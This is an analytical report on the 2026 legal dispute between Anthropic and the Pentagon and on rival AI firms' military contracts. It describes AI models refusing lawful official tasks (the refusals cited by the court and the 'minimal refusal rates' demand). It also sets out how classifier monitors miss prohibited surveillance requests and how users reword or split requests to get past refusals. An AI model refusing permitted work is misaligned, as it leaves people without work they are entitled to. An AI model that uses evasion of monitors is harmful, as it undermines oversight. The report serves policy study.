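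Civilian agencies had moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. It gave these estimates while seeking relief in court, but the government did not dispute that contractors had begun reconsidering their use of Claude.

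### Anthropic's reasons for refusing

Anthropic's argument that Claude is not yet reliable enough is strongest for autonomous weapons. A person can correct a bad summary before acting on it, but if a model selects and attacks a target with nobody checking, a mistake may go unnoticed until someone has died. Language models make mistakes that their developers do not fully understand, and the risk grows when a model acts on its own over many steps.

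The company also made a reliability argument about surveillance, warning that using Claude to monitor people in the United States could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an AI agent asked to find a suspect's associates might follow each contact to further contacts and compile files the analyst never asked for, on hundreds of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

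But Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance was that existing law did not anticipate AI, and that would remain true even if Claude worked perfectly. In the past, an agency that lawfully held millions of records still needed people to read them, which limited what it could learn about any one person. A model can read them all, so a promise to follow the law gives little protection where the law relied on that practical limit. Anthropic also said that dropping the restrictions would contradict the values it was founded on.

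Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. This matters to whether Anthropic's position was fair, because the company was declining to sell for two purposes without trying to stop the department from pursuing them with another company's model.

If Anthropic objects to using Claude in autonomous weapons only because it is not yet reliable enough, the restriction should end when a later model is, and someone has to decide when that is. The restriction would not stop a determined Pentagon if the Pentagon made that decision, but giving it to Anthropic would let a private company determine when the military may use a capability it has bought. The two sides could have avoided this problem by agreeing in advance on a standard and having a third party test against it, although they would first have had to agree on an acceptable error rate.

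### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's argument begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can remove a software company's management. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with the administration, developed the point in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the argument that officials answerable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. A supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology therefore creates an operational risk even if it intends no harm.

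Private restrictions also create practical difficulties. For example, a hypothetical air defence system might use Claude to sort incoming objects and have to fire within 15 seconds. It could shoot down a missile with nobody aboard, or it could shoot down a crewed aircraft and kill people without a human decision. Officers would need to know beforehand whether a ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers such a system, and the company that wrote the ban would have its own view. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a planner who combined their models would have to satisfy all five. A single "any lawful use" clause avoids this, and the military already has lawyers who advise on what the law permits.

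"Veto" nevertheless overstates what Anthropic could do. It could neither see nor control how a delivered model was used, so it could respond to a breach only by complaining, suing or declining to supply the next model. Of these, declining to supply the next model would matter most to a department that had built its systems around Claude, so the Pentagon had reason to worry about depending on a supplier that set conditions. It could address that worry by buying from another developer. Lin accepted throughout that the Pentagon was free to do so, and the other developers' agreements suggest that it had other suppliers available.

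The word "lawful" also leaves much of the decision to the customer. The department's own lawyers would normally judge whether a use is legal, often in secret, and courts may not review their judgment for years, if ever. The clause therefore protects the public only as well as existing law and those lawyers do, and Anthropic had objected that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

### The alleged approval role and the question about an operation

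In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained the phrase three weeks later in a sworn declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions.

Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, since a ban with exceptions is milder than one without. A commander could still prefer the absolute ban, because planners can work around it in advance. If they have to phone the company for an exception, the operation depends on the company's answer, perhaps while an attack is under way. Michael's objection to that was reasonable, but his phrase suggested something broader than a procedure for granting exceptions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations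 beyond its usage policy.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had asked a contractor about a military operation. According to RedState, Anthropic submitted media reports to the court that identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The executive might have been asking whether Claude could do the task, whether the operation was legal or whether it was right, and the evidence before Lin does not show which. Michael did not claim that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Before the February directives, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

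The D.C. Circuit gave this episode more weight. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left the department unsure that the model would perform as expected. One executive's question is weak evidence that a model would fail, but somewhat better evidence that people at Anthropic might read the restrictions more broadly than the Pentagon did. That possibility was the department's real objection to including the restrictions in the contract.

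### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth signed two designations on the same day, each under a different law. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers the Pentagon's national security systems, while 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), applies across federal purchasing. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The company challenged the § 4713 designation there and took the § 3252 designation and the February directives to Lin's court in California.

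Congress wrote § 3252 after a 2010 Senate report on the danger that the global trade in computer parts posed to military networks. The Pentagon's instructions two years later described the threat as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. The 2018 act has a similar definition, but the outcome of the two cases depended heavily on small differences in wording.

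| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pentagon national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" the system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" the product |
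| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |

The D.C. Circuit had to decide what Congress meant by "manipulates." An adversary who subverts a system is plainly an enemy. "Any person" who "manipulates" a product might be one too, because the word often means dishonest influence, but an engineer can also manipulate a machine's settings to help its owner.

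### Judge Lin's ruling on retaliation

Lin decided most of the California case for Anthropic, and her decision centers on free speech. Under the First Amendment, the government may not punish a company for speaking on a public question. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

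The government argued that the case involved a contract, not speech. Lin replied that a company can speak on a public issue while negotiating a contract about it, and that Amodei had done so. She concluded from the government's own words that it had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that its risk level rose when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The directives came one day after Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the government granted the company security clearances and praised its work.

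The government also failed to persuade Lin that the refusal alone would have led to the same measures. Its lawyers wrote that the department still feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin reasoned that if the danger existed whatever the contract said, signing the contract would not have removed it, so the refusal to sign could not explain the designation.

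The government also argued that it would have broken off negotiations if Anthropic's speech had been the problem. Lin thought the March emails supported the opposite conclusion. Michael was still working towards a deal in private while Hegseth and Trump were punishing the company in public, which suggested to her that the department could tolerate Anthropic's negotiating position but not its public criticism.

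This reading fits the timing well, but the events are also consistent with Michael wanting a settlement when Hegseth had already decided against one. That would explain the friendly email without assuming a plan to make an example of the company, but not why Michael, in his memorandum justifying the designation, cited Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a reason for it.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She held that, under § 3252, a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion. The law also permits an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the department had left no record of which alternatives it considered. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the recommendation to Hegseth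 relied on an analysis from the chief information officer. The department conceded procedural errors.

Lin did not treat the refusals at the public health agency or Anthropic's control over training as signs of danger. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings users cannot inspect. The government's only remaining reason for treating Claude differently was its distrust of the company. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive violated the constitutional separation of powers.

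### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

On April 8, the three judges who would later decide the Washington case refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. In its order, the D.C. Circuit also told both sides to address several questions, including whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

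That question became central because the government dropped its claim about deployed models and relied instead on what Anthropic could do before deployment. At the oral argument in May, two of the judges seemed satisfied with that argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But unpredictability alone could not justify singling out Anthropic, because all such models are unpredictable.

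Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, found that Anthropic stood apart in its willingness to restrict its customers. His central reasoning, according to MeriTalk, was that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude would "fail to engage" when needed. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain purposes, and it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas concluded from these two known facts that the company might train its restrictions on Pentagon use into a future model.

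This partly answers Lin's objection that a signature would not have removed the danger. Anthropic could still have trained restrictions into Claude after signing, but its refusal to sign was evidence that it might want to. A department that has to guess how a supplier will act in the future can reasonably consider what the supplier insists on now.

The majority still had to show that such training was a supply chain risk under § 4713. Anthropic argued that Congress meant something sinister by "manipulate", because the word ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious tampering. The National Law Review reports that the majority rejected this, finding that "manipulate" does not consistently imply a bad motive. On that reading, a developer that deliberately trains a model to refuse tasks is manipulating how it works. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions",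 according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, but it held that the definition depends on what the company does and not on its reasons.

The wording gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, the introduction of unwanted functions, so it knew how to require malice and did not do so for "manipulate". A good argument on the other side is that if "manipulate" covers every deliberate change to a product, the list hardly needed to mention sabotage or malicious functions, because both are deliberate changes. Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

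The majority's definition is also so broad that it does little to limit whom the Pentagon may exclude. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them manipulate their products in this sense. RedState reports that Katsas considered such manipulation by Anthropic a "certainty" and not merely a risk. Any limits have to come from the law's other conditions, which require the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would do. Courts defer heavily to such findings, as this one did.

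### The refusals cited by the majority

The majority also relied on past refusals, noting that restrictions trained into Claude had already prevented it from performing tasks that government users requested. At least one of these refusals is probably the one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Descriptions by Steptoe and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer both fit that agency, but neither firm names it. If PJ Media's account of the record is right, the court may have been referring to more than one agency.

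If the public health case was the main example, it is weak support for the majority's fear. Those refusals show that training can accidentally obstruct official work, but the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would obstruct it deliberately, by training its two contractual restrictions into a model for the military. The accounts of the opinion describe no case in which Anthropic had done so.

Examples from Claude Gov would be more relevant, because Anthropic had trained those models for security agencies. But even these examples would show an attempt to enforce the contract only if the refused tasks involved autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans.

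### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. In passages quoted by MeriTalk, she argued that the government had read the 2018 act too broadly. Congress passed it to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and she did not think Congress meant it to cover American companies that openly build safety restrictions into their products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

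According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the act's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is almost certainly missing a "not", since this contradicts her own words.

Her emphasis on openness suggests a distinction between hidden functions and announced restrictions, which the majority's definition omits. A hidden function is dangerous because the buyer cannot plan for it, whereas a buyer who knows about a restriction can test for it, negotiate over it or choose another product. The majority could answer that Anthropic had announced its policy but not exactly what it had trained Claude to refuse, and that a model can refuse things its developer never intended. That answer is fair, but it applies to every supplier of such models.

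### Where the two rulings conflict

Katsas and Rao wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling. Their readings of the statutes don't conflict, because Lin interpreted a law about adversaries and Katsas and Rao interpreted one about any person. Anthropic could therefore be a supply chain risk under one law but not the other.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that he excluded the company because it refused a contract term that the department considered essential. Hegseth signed both designations on March 3, after the same negotiations. The findings differ partly because Lin was also judging the president's order to every agency and the ban on contractors' commercial dealings, neither of which had much to do with securing military systems. The § 4713 designation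 looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision on its own.

The courts also differed on fair procedure. Lin thought Anthropic should have had a chance to answer before the government acted. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the department promptly told the company of its exclusion, gave reasons and let it contest the decision afterwards. Hegseth had found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action under the 2018 act. That finding is hard to reconcile with Michael's email the next morning.

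Anthropic lost its largest dispute with a government customer, but the Pentagon did not get the full punishment it had announced. Together the rulings allow the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. They do not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's decision removed the wider ban on doing business with the company.

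### Continued dealings over Mythos

The government never entirely stopped working with Anthropic. On April 7, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model to defend computer systems. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos to anyone outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. Anthropic says it also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

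Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17. According to news reports from around that time, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules under which agencies could use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. If those reports are accurate, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was installing a new Anthropic model while the rest of the department had orders to remove the old ones.

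Lin treated these dealings as further evidence that the government did not believe its own account of the risk. An official could reply that searching software for weaknesses is different from running a weapon, and that a supplier's conditions matter less for tasks they don't cover. That reply would fit if the disagreement were only about two uses of Claude, but in March the Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove every Anthropic product from all their systems, whatever they used it for.

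### Removal and the request for a rehearing

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for its offices to remove Claude passed on September 1, 2026. Lin's March preliminary injunction never required the department to keep using the model, and the § 4713 designation remained in force throughout. But the removal was apparently still unfinished more than three weeks later, because a September 25 Associated Press report, carried by myMotherLode, describes the ruling as allowing the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude.

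On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, a procedure in which all the court's active judges can replace a three-judge panel's decision. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is surprising because the ruling's definition of manipulation covers every developer that trains a model to refuse.

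Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, especially since Morse chose them because they ended in reversal. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction is before the Ninth Circuit, where both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

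## The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI

Anthropic's main competitors accepted the "any lawful use" term that it had refused. The companies had started in similar positions. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools, and it wanted the companies to understand national security needs better (CDAO, 2025), so the Pentagon was also paying for feedback.

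The Pentagon initially committed far less than the ceiling, which is the most it can spend. OpenAI's award became public a month before the other three. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department had set aside just under $2 million for it, about 1 per cent of the ceiling. HigherGov, a procurement database, lists a potential value of $1,999,999 and an end date that has moved from June 2026 to June 2027, though later orders, especially classified ones, may be missing from that record. The rest of the money depends on whether the department is satisfied with what it receives, so a developer has good reason to build what officials ask for.

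Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, which produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the documents. The news site is openly critical of military AI and is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it quotes the contracts directly.

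### From an operational need to a prototype

The Pentagon and the companies begin by choosing use cases, which requires information from both sides. An "information sharing" provision in all four agreements lets officials brief the companies on missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief officials on how well their models perform and what later ones may be able to do. If the Pentagon wanted a tool to reroute fuel deliveries when a port closes, for example, its planners would explain the task, the company would judge whether its model could do it, and together they would decide what the prototype has to do.

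While the company builds the prototype, the department can give it benchmark datasets, which are test tasks with a way of scoring the answers. A benchmark turns an operational need into something a developer can train towards, and the scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. If a model in the fuel example gets one point for a workable route and nothing for a bad route or an admission that it lacks the data, it will score best by always proposing a route. If it loses a point for a bad route, it will score better by admitting that it lacks the data whenever its route is more likely to fail than to work. The datasets are not public, so outsiders cannot check how they score such admissions.

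Users then try the prototype. The agreements provide for technical meetings and tabletop exercises, in which company and Pentagon staff work through an imagined crisis. The Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That wording covers the models themselves, not just the software around them, but it does not show that any company retrained a model under these agreements. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts support her account of close cooperation, but the government's extensive redactions make it harder to confirm what the engineers were building.

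If the prototype succeeds, US law generally allows the department to award a production contract without a second competition, provided the first award was competitive. The department can also amend the agreement. The Intercept found that later versions added new deliverables, and the 2026 agreements for classified networks grew out of such amendments.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest. A developer knows more than anyone else about its unreleased models, so the Pentagon should ask for its forecast. But a company that hopes to sell the next model has a reason to describe its risks as manageable, so the Pentagon needs its own tests to check the forecast. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial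 Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that officials should have been more open about how they would examine the four companies' testing, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail).

### GenAI.mil and other deliveries

The best-documented deliveries are general products, not the prototypes. Some reach staff through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for using AI tools in unclassified work, including sensitive work. Google supplies a government version of Gemini. Salcedo reported in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026) that the Pentagon added two more models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, in April 2026.

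OpenAI took longer to join the portal. In June 2026, it expected ChatGPT to appear there early the next month (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). The Pentagon added it on August 31 after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The two-month delay suggests that even a supplier in good standing had to wait for the department's checks.

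Less information is available about xAI. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that the company announced both its award and that its products were available to purchase. Anthropic was already supplying Claude Gov through partners and had begun work towards a prototype service. It is unclear how much of the funding for any of these products came from the $200 million agreements.

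### The agreements for classified networks

Until early 2026, Claude was the only model available on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive work. xAI was the first competitor to accept the Pentagon's terms for those systems. By February 23, while Anthropic was still negotiating, xAI had agreed to allow "all lawful use" of its Grok model in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

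OpenAI followed on February 27, within hours of President Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's stand earlier that day, as Fortune (2026) noted. Google amended its contract on April 27 to allow Gemini on classified networks, Tom's Hardware reported.

None of the three agreements is public in full. OpenAI published excerpts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), but when The Intercept (2026) asked in March for specific contract language, the company sent only links to Altman's earlier statements. The wording of Google's agreement comes from press accounts such as eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, which rely on reporting by The Information. The government had not released Google's or xAI's classified agreements by September.

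| | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | "all lawful purposes" | "all lawful use" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Stated limits | Domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, all with qualifications | No public text | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but no right to veto lawful decisions |
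| Runtime safeguards | OpenAI runs them and claims full discretion | No public text | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Developer's staff | Engineers work with military units, and cleared safety researchers take part | No public text | No public text for classified work |
| Known amendments | Surveillance wording added in March 2026 | None | None |

### The limits in OpenAI's contract

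OpenAI lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract clauses it published are narrower. Under them, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control over a weapon, the clause does not stop the model from directing it. The Pentagon writes the department policy, and its current directive requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

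OpenAI says that even if the Pentagon loosens its policy later, use of the model must still meet current standards, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the weapons directive by date, January 25, 2023, but elsewhere refers to "applicable" laws and directives without specifying a version. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question.

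OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the surveillance clause within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this would have left the Pentagon free to use location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. After widespread criticism, Altman asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. They agreed that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and that this ban covers commercially acquired data. Altman told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

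The amendment closed one gap, but the word "intentionally" leaves another. If the model gathered information on Americans whom nobody had set out to monitor, as Anthropic had warned it might, the department could argue that the clause does not apply. The clause does not protect people abroad. A source told Goldman (2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*) that OpenAI's leaders had told staff that foreign surveillance had been their most difficult concern about the deal.

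OpenAI also says that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency will not use its services, but the two clauses it published with the amendment do not include this promise. OpenAI wrote in its post that serving these agencies would require a new agreement, while Altman wrote that it would require "a follow-on modification", which is usually easier to obtain.

A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance'". The department could easily accept the wording because, according to OpenAI, it already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. The clause mostly restates the law as the Pentagon understands it, whereas Anthropic had wanted a limit that would apply even where the law allowed more surveillance.

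### Safeguards in place of contract terms

OpenAI relies on technical measures as well as its contract to limit how the Pentagon uses its models. An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose, but it does not by itself oblige the developer to supply a model that will carry out every lawful request. A developer could therefore accept the clause and still apply its own limits through the model's training and runtime safeguards. OpenAI calls its combination of such measures a "safety stack". Its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI can operate and update classifiers, which are programs that flag suspect requests.

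A filter has one clear advantage over a usage policy, because it acts when the user sends the request, whereas a policy works only if users obey it or the developer discovers a breach. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and Claude Gov's runtime safeguard only recorded scores. OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. It probably meant Anthropic, and its criticism of the reliance on usage policies was fair. OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Anthropic had clearer prohibitions, but OpenAI has a better means of noticing violations if its description is accurate.

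Amodei attacked the arrangement in a memo to Anthropic's staff, apparently written within hours of OpenAI's announcement. According to The Decoder, he called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business, and Fortune (2026) reports that he later apologised for the leaked memo. His percentages were a general impression, so they matter less than his technical argument.

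Amodei argued that a model has no information about whether a person will check its answer before anyone acts on it (a "human in the loop"). For example, an officer might ask a model to rank 40 vehicles by how likely they are to carry a rocket launcher. The request looks the same whether the officer will study the ranking or a program will pass the top entry to a weapon, so a model trained not to direct autonomous weapons would have no reason to refuse it. Similarly, a list of telephone numbers does not show how an agency obtained it or whether the agency is monitoring the owners lawfully.

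OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only contract does not allow. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection, because a model in a data centre could choose the target and send the coordinates.

Rare prohibited requests are hard to pick out with a classifier. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which 1,000 belong to a prohibited surveillance programme. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about one alarm in twelve would be correct, and reviewers would have nearly 11,000 to check each day. They could save time by comparing offices, since one with 90 per cent of its requests flagged would stand out. But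 most surveillance tasks look like ordinary office work, and comparing offices won't help if the classifier flags the programme's requests no more often than anyone else's.

Technical safeguards therefore work best when the danger is visible in the request itself, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. They are much less effective against the two uses that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. OpenAI's staff may be more useful against those uses, because an engineer who works beside the users can learn what a request leaves out. The amended contract of February 27 allows OpenAI's engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The government redacted the contract's entire section on "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot tell how much the company is entitled to see.

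Google's reported terms leave less room for technical limits. If the government can have the filters adjusted on request, Google can rely only on the limits it has trained into the model. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company still opposed using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". The phrase "without appropriate human oversight" could apply to both uses, in which case Google would not oppose domestic mass surveillance that had such oversight.

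### When a model refuses a lawful order

Altman told employees on February 27 that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make the model comply. The clauses OpenAI later published contain no such promise.

If OpenAI's model declines to help an officer plan a lawful cyberattack on an enemy radar station, the officer can reword the request or divide it into smaller ones. An OpenAI engineer at the command might find that a classifier had made a mistake and have it corrected. If OpenAI intended the refusal, the officer can turn to another company's model. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said of the Google agreement that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. With several models available, a refusal stops the work only if all of them refuse, so the most permissive supplier largely sets the limit and the Pentagon loses little by respecting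 OpenAI's refusals.

The Pentagon still sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says that the department proposed this wording in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the final contract does not include it.

The evidence on the final contract is mixed. The Intercept had requested only executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number. The government may have released the wrong file. But even by OpenAI's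 account, the Pentagon asked for a model that refused as little as possible.

Such a demand could undo the strategy of keeping limits in the technology, because a refusal rate includes both mistaken and intended refusals. For example, if a model declined 100 of 10,000 requests, 80 by mistake and 20 to prevent uses the developer opposes, the developer could halve the rate by correcting mistakes but could reach zero only by giving up its limits.

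The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic in September added a legal risk, because the majority counted trained restrictions as manipulation of the product. OpenAI had presented trained refusals and other technical safeguards as better protection than usage policies. The company is in a safer position than Anthropic as long as the Pentagon accepts its safety stack, but a later defence secretary could reject it.

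### Responses from employees

When news of Google's likely agreement leaked, close to 600 employees signed an open letter opposing it, according to Fortune (2026), though eWeek reports more than 600, many of them from Google DeepMind. In 2018, protests and several resignations had led Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. This time the company went ahead and said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of suppliers, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would not have kept frontier models off the classified networks.

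In February, Google withdrew from another military project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware cites. A company can decide more easily about a drone swarm than about a general model because it knows in advance what the swarm is for.

Altman told OpenAI staff about the emerging agreement only a few hours before he announced it, which gave them little time to object. He later answered questions about it on X, and the surveillance amendment came within three days of the announcement.

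### New suppliers and OpenAI's later principles

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology on classified systems. The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then included xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics", so it is unclear whether the May agreements changed the terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already accepted.

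OpenAI restated its limits in a set of national security principles on July 8. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". This wording is stronger than the clause it published in February, which applied only where law or policy required human control. OpenAI may have obtained a stricter clause since then or summarised the old one loosely.

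The company also backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a "five-second rule" to give a human operator time to think before an AI weapon acts. Such a law would apply to every supplier, so an officer could not avoid it by switching to a more permissive model. When Google made its agreement in April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing such limits.

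## Federal rules on political neutrality in purchased models

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which directs agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. These are AI models trained on vast amounts of data to answer requests in ordinary language, so the order covers products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The order concerns the content of a model's answers, whereas the Pentagon's disputes with developers were about what its staff may do with a model.

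The order, published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

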